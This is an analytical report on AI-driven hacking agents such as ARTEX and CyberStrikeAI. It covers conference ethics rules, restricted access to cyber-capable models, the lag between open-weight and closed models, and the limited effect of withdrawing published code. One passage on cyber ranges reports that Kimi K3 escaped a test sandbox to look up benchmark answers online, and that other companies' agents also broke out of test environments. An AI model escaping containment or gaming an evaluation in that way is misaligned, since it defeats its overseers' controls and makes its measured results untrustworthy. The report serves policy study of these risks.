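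The sample is also small. Eight of the 54 papers (15%) reported a concrete mitigation, so two more would raise the share to 19%. The audit's authors wrote five of the 54 papers, so they were partly assessing their own work. They found preprints by searching for papers that cited either of two early studies, one of which was among those five, so they could not find preprints that cited neither.

These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The audit is good evidence that papers on attack agents seldom explain how anyone will limit misuse. It can't show whether the 2026 rules helped, because most of the papers predate them.

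### Why papers with code discuss misuse more

Of the 54 papers, 27 released code or prompts that attackers could use. Of these, 70% recognised the dual-use risk, compared with 44% of the 27 that released neither.

One likely explanation is that authors who publish code have a decision to justify. In the other group, only four papers withheld or restricted code for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention whether it was available. Authors who omit this may generally say less about the consequences of their work.

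Preprints may account for part of the difference. Of the 19 papers from the second search, 68% released code or prompts, compared with 40% of those from Scopus. The second-search papers also discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, perhaps because preprints have no page limit. The difference could also be chance, since with groups this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if releasing code were unrelated to discussing misuse.

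Four papers in each group reported a concrete mitigation, so the extra discussion did not lead to more concrete action. In the group that released nothing, those four were the ones that had deliberately withheld or restricted their code.

### Open science and exemptions

Conferences also want authors to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper, so that other researchers can check the results and build on them. For an attack agent, this can mean publishing a tool that criminals would want.

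In 2026, USENIX Security warned in its *Ethics and open science policy* that it would reject papers whose authors did not share their artefacts, even after conditional acceptance. But its call for papers let authors withhold artefacts if they explained why, for instance to keep attack methods from adversaries "before defenses are deployed". In its call for artefacts, USENIX Security gave exploits for unpatched flaws as an example of what authors could withhold. It still expected them to share everything else, and threatened to reject their papers if they withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

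That exception suits a single exploit better than an agent, because it is unclear when defences against an agent count as deployed. An author could argue that they never will, while a reviewer could reply that defences against known flaws already exist.

The 2027 rules fit agents better. USENIX Security now accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping artefacts private, and doesn't mention an end date for that risk. It asks authors to give reviewers the private material if possible, and reviewers must keep it confidential. They can then check whether the agent works while it remains private.

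However, the same rules make it easier to release an agent's code than to withhold it. Every paper must still have an open-science section, so an author who withholds the code has to explain why, but one who releases it doesn't have to include an ethics section, although reviewers can ask for more information. For attack agents, requiring an explanation for either choice would make more sense.

IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share artefacts but does not require it, so they can withhold an agent's code without an exemption. This policy avoids pressuring them to publish something dangerous, but it also lets them withhold code for worse reasons, such as keeping an advantage over rival researchers.

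Confidential review can't fully replace public code. A few reviewers may miss a mistake that later researchers would have found, and other researchers can't use the agent as a baseline for testing new ones. Authors can partly make up for this by publishing the test network, the scoring method and detailed results, so that others can run their own agents on the same tasks even if they can't repeat the original experiment. Public code doesn't guarantee an exact repeat either, because the company that hosts the model may change or withdraw it.

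### A checklist for authors

Happe and Cito turned the 2026 rules into a checklist for papers about offensive tools and added some requirements of their own. Authors should:

- include a separate ethics section;
- identify several groups that the work affects, and say how;
- weigh the benefits and harms, and explain why they continued and published;
- reduce the harms or list those that remain, both in the laboratory and in real use;
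- describe concrete ways in which someone could misuse the agent;
- explain how better models could change this assessment;
- consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other organisations' systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet;
- report vulnerabilities to vendors and safeguard failures to model providers;
- advise defenders on how to protect themselves against the tool.

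Happe and Cito go further than most conference rules. They recommend consulting an ethics board about tests of agents with internet access, even if the target's owner has agreed to the test, because the agent might attack somebody else by accident.

The checklist has a question about why the authors published the research, but no separate question about why they published the code. Happe and colleagues come closer to addressing the code in their proposal for a structured dual-use assessment. It would cover how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether a release can be reversed, and how easily others could use the agent.

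### Whether the rules will change what authors do

Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the risks. The rules that require action often don't apply to attack agents. If researchers test an agent on an isolated network with no human participants, they usually don't need review by an ethics board. If the agent finds no new vulnerabilities, they have nothing to disclose to a vendor. An author could follow all the rules and still publish an agent while admitting that criminals might use it.

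Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders. They would replace the question of who could be harmed with questions about what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm a paper's authors accept.

Interviews by Hantke and colleagues give some support to these doubts. Two junior researchers admitted copying ethics text from other papers or having a language model write it. A former chair said almost everyone hated the mandatory section, mainly because of rejections over formalities.

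But more than half of the interviewees said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One said the 2025 rules had made them think about ethics more than any other conference's had. People who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more interested in it than most, so the effect on other authors may be weaker.

Required statements are still useful, because reviewers can question a written claim. But they will probably change few releases unless reviewers are also willing to call the stated precautions inadequate. Reviewers could then make acceptance depend on better advice for defenders or on keeping part of the code private.

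### Papers and programs that avoid the gate

The six conferences publish only a small part of this research. Of the 54 papers on Happe and Cito's list, only two appeared at one of them: PentestGPT at USENIX Security in 2024 and an agent called Perses at AsiaCCS in 2025. The others were preprints or appeared in journals or at other conferences, some of which may have their own ethics rules. Even strict enforcement at all six would have covered less than 4% of the sample.

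Two leading conferences, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, let authors post a preprint while the paper is still under review. If the authors also release the code, thousands of people may have downloaded it before an ethics committee objects.

Authors can also take a rejected paper elsewhere. Two of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about this, because a paper in a lesser venue does little for its author's career. That may deter academics, but the venue's prestige makes no difference to someone who wants to run the agent.

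Independent developers can release attack agents without going through a conference. ARTEX and Cairn, the agents in the most detailed incident reports, came from developers using pseudonyms. Academic review still matters because other people build on researchers' code, as Happe and colleagues point out. A conference could make its review more useful by asking authors to hold back an agent's code until the ethics questions are settled, even if they post the paper earlier. But this would affect only authors who want the conference's approval.

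## Restricting access instead of publishing

An author who thinks an attack agent is too dangerous to publish can still let people benefit from it without handing it over to everyone. Researchers call such arrangements structured access. AI companies have tried several since April 2026, mostly with models, and their experience gives some idea of who benefits and how long the protection lasts.

### The options between release and secrecy

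| Option | What outsiders can check | What attackers can get | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything, including how the agent behaves with other models | A working harness that nobody can recall | Nobody |
| Results only | Whether the claims are plausible | Knowledge of what is possible, and perhaps of the design | Researchers and defenders who want to run the agent |
| Harness without its instructions | The code and its safety checks, but not the results | Most of the program; a skilled person can write new instructions | Mainly beginners |
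| Code for vetted users | Vetted users can check everything; others have to trust them | Nothing, unless a copy leaks | People without an employer or credentials |
| Monitored service | How well the agent performs, but not how it works | Whatever they can do before the operator notices | People who can't pay or can't share their data |
| Closed test network | Only what the operator or an auditor reports | Nothing, unless the agent escapes or someone steals it | Everyone else, until the operator shares its findings |

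Readers have to take a lot on trust when an agent's developer publishes only the results, but there are ways to reduce this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, many of them still unpatched. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code computed from a text that comes out different if anyone alters the text. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them at the time. An agent's developer could do the same with the records of test runs. A hash can't show that the records are genuine, so an independent tester would still need to see the agent.

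Leaving out an agent's instructions withholds much of its method, but this compromise probably protects less as models improve and need less guidance. Anyone who writes new instructions can also share them with everybody else.

Restricting the code to vetted users works only if all of them keep it safe. Giving them a program without readable source code adds little protection because language models can turn such programs back into source code, as Happe and colleagues point out.

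A monitored service gives the author more control than any option except a closed network. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the operator can also improve the safeguards or withdraw the model later. An attack agent's author could go further by letting customers order a test of their own systems without letting them direct the agent. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets similar terms for security firms that use its models for clients. The firm's staff run the model, and the client receives only work that the staff have reviewed.

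Authors can also widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In February 2019, it published a small version and held back the largest because people might use it to produce misleading text. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

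Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a public report within 90 days. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best evidence that defenders could use the model well.

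Anthropic soon widened access. On 2 June it added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

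*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, explains that Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Protection therefore depends on how well the safeguards and identity checks work, and no longer on keeping the model from the public.

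Safeguards also block honest users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as strong. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

### Who qualifies for vetted access

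Since 6 October, Anthropic's vetting programme has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing; developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
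| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Building an attack agent falls under Red Team Access, so an independent developer can't get approval for it. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Universities can apply as organisations, but the evidence Anthropic lists for this tier suits companies' own testing teams, security firms and government teams, so a research group that builds prototypes may find it hard to qualify.

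Applicants for the two higher tiers must also carry out background checks and use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These conditions are demanding, but a stolen account would give an intruder the same access as its owner, and groups using ARTEX have already stolen accounts for AI models. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, with some exceptions for organisations, so firms whose clients forbid data retention may be unable to take part.

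Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier, so the operator of a foreign power grid might hesitate to describe the grid's weaknesses when applying.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Happe and colleagues describe the two models' capabilities as comparable, and AISI found that the models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

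On 30 April, OpenAI limited access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted on the site.

The release of GPT-5.5 probably reduced the protection Anthropic's decision could provide, because an attacker without access to Mythos could try a comparable model. That attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, which is harder than running an unrestricted model privately. By June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the two companies' policies looked very similar.

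### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, had fewer options. It publishes its models' weights, so any lasting restriction has to be part of the model itself.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company announced the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It removed the material from both the training data and the environments in which the model practised tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI models can do in hacking.

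On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The removal therefore reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

Moonshot measured a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model. The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that to below it, so Moonshot seems to have achieved its aim on this test. But attackers lose little, because they can use DeepSeek's model instead.

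At the launch, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures. Outsiders can test the released weights but not the unfiltered version, so they can't confirm how much difference the filtering made.

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed the public release of its GLM-5.3 model. In August it gave the model only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By 16 October the research group Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking (*Open-weight models*), so the partners' head start lasted about two months at most.

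### Building attack agents but keeping them in audited ranges

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expected measures like Moonshot's to have a limited effect. They argue that a model can attack systems because it can reason about them and write code, so removing examples of attacks from its training leaves most of that ability in place. An agent can also look up what it needs while it works. They think access controls fail too, once similar models are widely available.

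Their position paper, published in February, therefore proposes that defenders build strong attack agents themselves and keep them confined. They assume an attacker who wants money and is short of time. This attacker doesn't need to defeat any particular victim, and can profit despite a low success rate if each attempt is cheap. The operator of the large Cairn campaign, who broke into roughly one site in twelve, fits this description well.

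Ordinary searches for flaws don't show which ones such an attacker would actually exploit. Zhuo and colleagues want agents that carry out the whole attack, so that defenders can see this in advance. Their plan has several steps:

- Researchers build tests that cover complete attacks, including stages that existing tests leave out.
- They train agents in cyber ranges, which are replicas of real networks. An exploit there either works or fails, which makes it easy to reward success.
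- They test each version of an agent, and its score determines where it may run.
- The strongest agents run only in audited ranges, cut off from the internet, with a tamper-evident record of every action.
- Researchers use those records to write patches and to train defensive agents, which can only detect, analyse and repair flaws. They release the defensive agents and keep the attack agents in the range.

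The agents in this plan improve through further training, so a leaked copy could be much more capable than a harness like ARTEX running on the same original model.

Zhuo and colleagues admit that the training would be difficult, because records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain and agents were still poor at using specialised security tools. That objection has since weakened. The best result they listed for CyberGym, a test based on known flaws in real software, was 28.9%. By August, Z.ai was reporting 84.5% for GLM-5.3, though the two set-ups may differ.

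Containment is a more serious problem. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have also broken out of test environments. A range has to closely resemble a real network for its lessons to be useful, but an agent trained to break into such networks may also be good at escaping the range. Physical isolation would help, but it makes a range more expensive and harder to share.

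It is also unclear whether defensive findings can be separated from offensive ones. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A range that produces many patches also gives attackers many clues, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how quickly users get the updates.

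The paper's criticism of access controls also applies to its own plan. If restricted models leak and other people rebuild them, the same will eventually happen to the agents in the ranges. The best answer is that the restriction only has to last until defenders have repaired enough.

### Who controls the best tools

Zhuo and colleagues leave open who would run the ranges. A few AI companies and governments are the most likely candidates because they have the strongest models and the money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes vetted access as a new source of power for AI companies, which help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's launch partners, which presumably gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

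Defenders outside these programmes may be the ones who most need help. Anthropic has tried to reach some of them. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, but the company still chooses the recipients. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such large projects. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but a small number of people would still decide who gets access.

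Publishing everything avoids this concentration of power but gives attackers the same tools. A less drastic remedy would be to publish the criteria for access, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it makes every decision itself.

### How much time restriction buys

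Restricting a model keeps its abilities from attackers at most until someone publishes an equally capable one. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had from 7 April until October or early November to find flaws, get them patched and get the patches installed. The main PHP flaw took 71 days to go from a working attack to a patch. At that pace, owners would have 16 to 20 weeks to install a patch before an equivalent open model appeared if the flaw was reported on 7 April, but only 8 to 12 weeks if it was reported on 2 June, when the second group of organisations joined.

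The real period could be longer. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The gap is also much wider on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

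It could also be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. A leak or theft would also end the restriction immediately.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such progress had made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant. The V8 results suggest that this claim was premature for the most difficult attacks, though it is more accurate for simpler attacks that rely on weak passwords and missing patches.

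### Why a public harness weakens the restriction

Restricting a closed model does little to stop an attacker who can do the job with an open one. ARTEX comes without a model, and the FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models. Denying those attackers access to Mythos would have made a difference only where they needed abilities their own models lacked.

Open-weight models also rarely refuse. In one evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the best closed American models.

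Price also affects which model an attacker would choose. AISI measured how far agents got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, so extra attempts might not help against a difficult target, but it could easily be the better choice for attacking thousands of poorly defended ones.

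For these reasons, a harness's author can't rely on model companies to limit the harm. Building the harness to work only with a monitored closed model would help until somebody changed the code. Keeping the harness private would delay other people only until they built an equivalent. That wouldn't necessarily take six or seven months, because Epoch AI's figure describes models. With ARTEX and Cairn already in circulation, it could take almost no time for an ordinary harness, and considerably longer for one that makes open-weight models succeed at attacks they can't yet manage.

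## Withdrawing an agent after release

An author who regrets publishing an attack agent can delete the repository, but not the copies other people have made. On GitHub, any user can fork a public project, which creates their own copy of it. If the owner deletes the original, the forks stay online and GitHub treats one of them as the new original. People who downloaded the files also keep them.

Deleting the repository still ends official updates and removes the best-known source of the agent. The owners of two widely used agents tried this in autumn 2026.

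### ARTEX

On 7 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that attackers were using ARTEX, and its developer, Autumn-27, removed it from GitHub the next day. Autumn-27 left a statement there, quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), denying any connection with the attackers and calling malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source and that updates would stop.

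This response came soon after the report but well after the misuse began. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the attackers CrowdStrike described had left files exposed on the internet in mid-August, about seven weeks earlier. Autumn-27 may not have known about the misuse, since developers can't see who runs a program they offer for download.

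An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times as many stars as the original gained in its first ten weeks. On 20 November it was being forked about every two minutes. The translation clearly reached a much larger audience than the original, although forking a project doesn't mean running it.

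Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox (2026) asked them about requests to take it down, and the article's title, *I’m not going to remove the repository*, is apparently one distributor's answer. The reason, according to the title of the longer article, is that the code has already spread everywhere. This is true, and one person's refusal probably makes little difference, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this kind of argument when setting a norm.

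The FBI lists a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, among the ways attackers can still get the tool, but does not name the seller. The seller may not be Autumn-27, because The Hacker News counts a build called ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks.

### CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the open-source agent CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reports that the company promised to keep the free version available and add controls against misuse. It also planned a paid edition that would record everything the agent did and let customers set permissions for each action. ThreatBook counted more than 2,300 networks already running CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook's chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities should not belong only to criminals and government hackers.

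Eight weeks later, on 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the free version immediately because attackers were increasingly using CyberStrikeAI and similar tools. It said it had "permanently removed" the project from GitHub and other open-source sites. The replacement is closed-source and available only to verified enterprises.

By then the code had spread. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports more than 1,300 forks, based on an archived copy of the project's page dated 10 October. The number may have been higher at the time of removal, almost seven weeks later. At least one independent fork was still on GitHub on 30 November. The controls ThreatBook had promised would have had little effect on these copies, because their owners could have ignored the new version.

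In its statement, ThreatBook also warns users to question the safety and reliability of any forks. The forks compete with its paid edition, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the danger is real. In November The Hacker News reported a backdoored Docker image of ARTEX, a ready-to-run package with a hidden way in. Someone who ran such a package could expose their own machine and everything the agent had collected, which for an honest tester could include a client's passwords and security weaknesses.

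After the withdrawal, attackers who already had a fork lost only the official updates. A small charity or a student who wanted to test a system had to choose between a stranger's copy and nothing from ThreatBook. Xue had warned about a similar situation in October.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

ARTEX runs on the operator's server, so investigators don't find the program on a victim's computer. Operators control the agents from a web page called a console, and some leave theirs open to the internet, where investigators can count them.

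The largest count comes from Intezer, the security company where Litvak studied attackers' use of open-source tools. According to The Hacker News, every build of ARTEX, including the translation and the renamed forks, has the same small browser icon. Intezer searched for that icon in records from Validin, a company that regularly crawls the internet.

| Who counted | Period | Result | Main limitation |
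|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Early November | 1,465 servers with an exposed console | About 650 belonged to two groups of identical servers, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations |
| Researchers cited by the FBI | Early November | More than 1,600 exposed consoles | Leaves out consoles behind firewalls |
| Intezer | Last week of its data, to 24 November | About 4,200 consoles online | Includes researchers and authorised testers |
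| Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal | Counts a console again if it moves to a new address |

The total of 8,427 covers almost six months, so it isn't comparable with the early November figures, which describe what was online at about that time. The figure of 4,200 is closer to comparable and suggests that the number of exposed consoles more than doubled in three weeks, although the methods differ. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre also said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

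### Why a console is not an attacker

Censys stressed that not all the consoles it counted were malicious, though TechRadar's article opens by saying they were. Security researchers set up ARTEX to study it, companies run it against their own networks, and many people probably tried it out of curiosity. In Intezer's data, the median console stayed reachable for eight days, and only 1,458 of the 8,427 (17%) lasted 30 days or more.

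Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 servers it examined, about one in ten, also ran at least one common attack tool, such as Cobalt Strike. The malicious share could be lower, because authorised testers also use Cobalt Strike, or higher, because attackers may keep their other tools elsewhere.

One attacker may also run many consoles. The operator of the large Cairn campaign appears to have had 14 panels. But ARTEX doesn't need a public console, and a careful attacker would hide it. The counts could therefore greatly overstate or understate the number of attackers. They are better evidence of how widely people were trying the program.

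### Did the removal do anything?

About 90% of the consoles Intezer found appeared after Autumn-27 deleted the repository, so the removal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. Most new operators were evidently using copies of the Chinese version, not the translation. About 80% of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify were in Chinese. Even if every console from before the removal was in Chinese, more than three-quarters of the later ones were too.

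New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. The Hacker News introduces these numbers with the remark that "the opposite happened". But the comparison skips September, when ARTEX was already growing quickly, so it does not show that the removal achieved nothing or backfired.

Intezer's figures imply that 831 consoles appeared before the removal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared through the end of August, so the total by then was probably no more than about 50. The other 780 or so must have appeared between then and 8 October, an average of more than 140 a week. So the weekly number of new consoles had grown at least tenfold while the original was still available.

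The removal also happened a day after CrowdStrike's report, and a long run of news stories followed. Some people must have heard of ARTEX only because of the attacks. Intezer's data can't separate the effect of that publicity from the effect of the removal.

The increase might have been larger without the removal. Autumn-27 might have kept improving the program, and newcomers would have had one trusted place to download it. The weekly number of new consoles rose very steeply before the removal, then stayed fairly steady at 900 to 1,300. The removal may have slowed the growth, or most people who were curious about ARTEX may have already heard of it.

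Researchers could better judge the effect of removing an agent by comparing it with other agents. Intezer used icons to count several agents over the same months and found that ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed. If a code host removed the most popular copy of one agent and left the other agents alone, researchers could check whether the number of new consoles for that agent fell relative to the others. One such comparison wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be much better evidence than the agent's own totals before and after the removal.

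### GitHub's rules on dual-use code

GitHub's policy on attack tools came out of a dispute over a single exploit. In March 2021, attackers were breaking into mail servers through Microsoft Exchange flaws that Microsoft had patched about a week earlier. A researcher, Nguyen Jang, published proof-of-concept code on GitHub, and GitHub removed it within hours.

Critics found it suspicious that a site owned by Microsoft had taken down an exploit for a Microsoft product. They also pointed out that a patch already existed, which is normally when researchers feel free to publish. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known malware researcher, defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

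GitHub then asked its users for comments and adopted new rules in June 2021. The rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools, including exploits and malware posted for research, and GitHub presumes that people post them with good intentions. The rules forbid using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling infected machines.

The rules make an exception in rare cases when attackers abuse dual-use code very widely. GitHub may then restrict the code to disrupt an attack that uses the site as its delivery channel. It would normally put the code behind a login and remove it only as a last resort, and the owner can appeal. The restriction is meant to be temporary where possible, and GitHub says it isn't meant to clear every copy of a tool from the site.

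A temporary restriction makes sense for an exploit like the one in 2021, because the restriction can end once most owners have patched their systems. But nobody can say when it would be safe to restore an agent's code.

The exception also fits agents badly because an attacker downloads ARTEX once and runs it on their own server. Victims' machines don't have to fetch anything from GitHub, so even heavy misuse may not count as using the site to deliver an attack. A strict reading of the 2021 rules would therefore leave most copies of an agent untouched, however many break-ins it contributes to.

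The events of 2026 are consistent with that reading. The owners withdrew both agents themselves, and GitHub was still hosting copies of each in the second half of November. The translation of ARTEX had been there for more than six weeks, and the FBI had publicly named the tool during that time.

### Faster takedowns

Earlier removal would probably work better. The English translation had no forks when it appeared on 8 October. If GitHub had removed it that day, somebody could have uploaded it again, but each new copy would have started without an audience. People who need a popular, well-documented page to get started are more likely to be beginners, and a published agent probably helps beginners most.

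The short life of most consoles supports the same conclusion. If half of them disappear within about eight days, the number online depends on a steady supply of new ones, and anything that reduced the supply would visibly lower that number within weeks. However, some of the new consoles belong to old operators who have moved to a new address and already have the code.

Withdrawing an agent quickly is hard in practice. Autumn-27 acted within a day of the first public report, but by then attackers had been using ARTEX for at least seven weeks. In August, when there were only a few dozen consoles, hardly anyone outside the attackers' circle had a reason to remove it. A code host that wanted to act that early would have to judge agents by what they can do, without evidence of misuse. That would be close to reviewing security tools before publication, which the 2021 rules avoid.

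The main objection to takedowns is that they mainly affect people who obey them, while criminals can switch to another tool. Censys found at least 70 servers running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, so some operators already had both agents before ThreatBook withdrew the first version of one of them. Takedowns also drive honest users towards unfamiliar copies, some of which may contain a backdoor.

Defenders also learn from the code. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds from 11 forks of ARTEX to work out how to detect them. Jungco (2026) reports in *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* that researchers have exposed security flaws in ARTEX itself. Such flaws are easier to find when the source code is public. Attackers running old copies may keep the flaws for a long time, now that no official developer is issuing fixes.

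This objection is strong against a late takedown but weaker against an early one. Large security companies already exchange malware samples privately and could do the same with attack agents, so they would lose little from a takedown. Independent researchers and small firms would lose more. A host could reduce that loss by keeping a restricted copy for people who explain why they need it, but the host would then have to decide which explanations to believe.

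By December 2026, taking down the remaining copies of ARTEX would have achieved much less than taking down the first few in October. It could still have made the program harder for newcomers to find. But there were thousands of forks, so GitHub would have had to keep searching for re-uploads, and other sites would have had to cooperate.

Another approach is to target the running consoles instead of the code, as police did with Cobalt Strike servers. Intezer's method produces a list of addresses for ARTEX, and shutting down a server interrupts whatever its agents are doing. But unlike a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, an attacker's copy of ARTEX may be identical to a tester's. Providers would therefore need evidence of an actual attack from each server. Consoles have a median life of eight days, so many would be gone before anyone had gathered that evidence.
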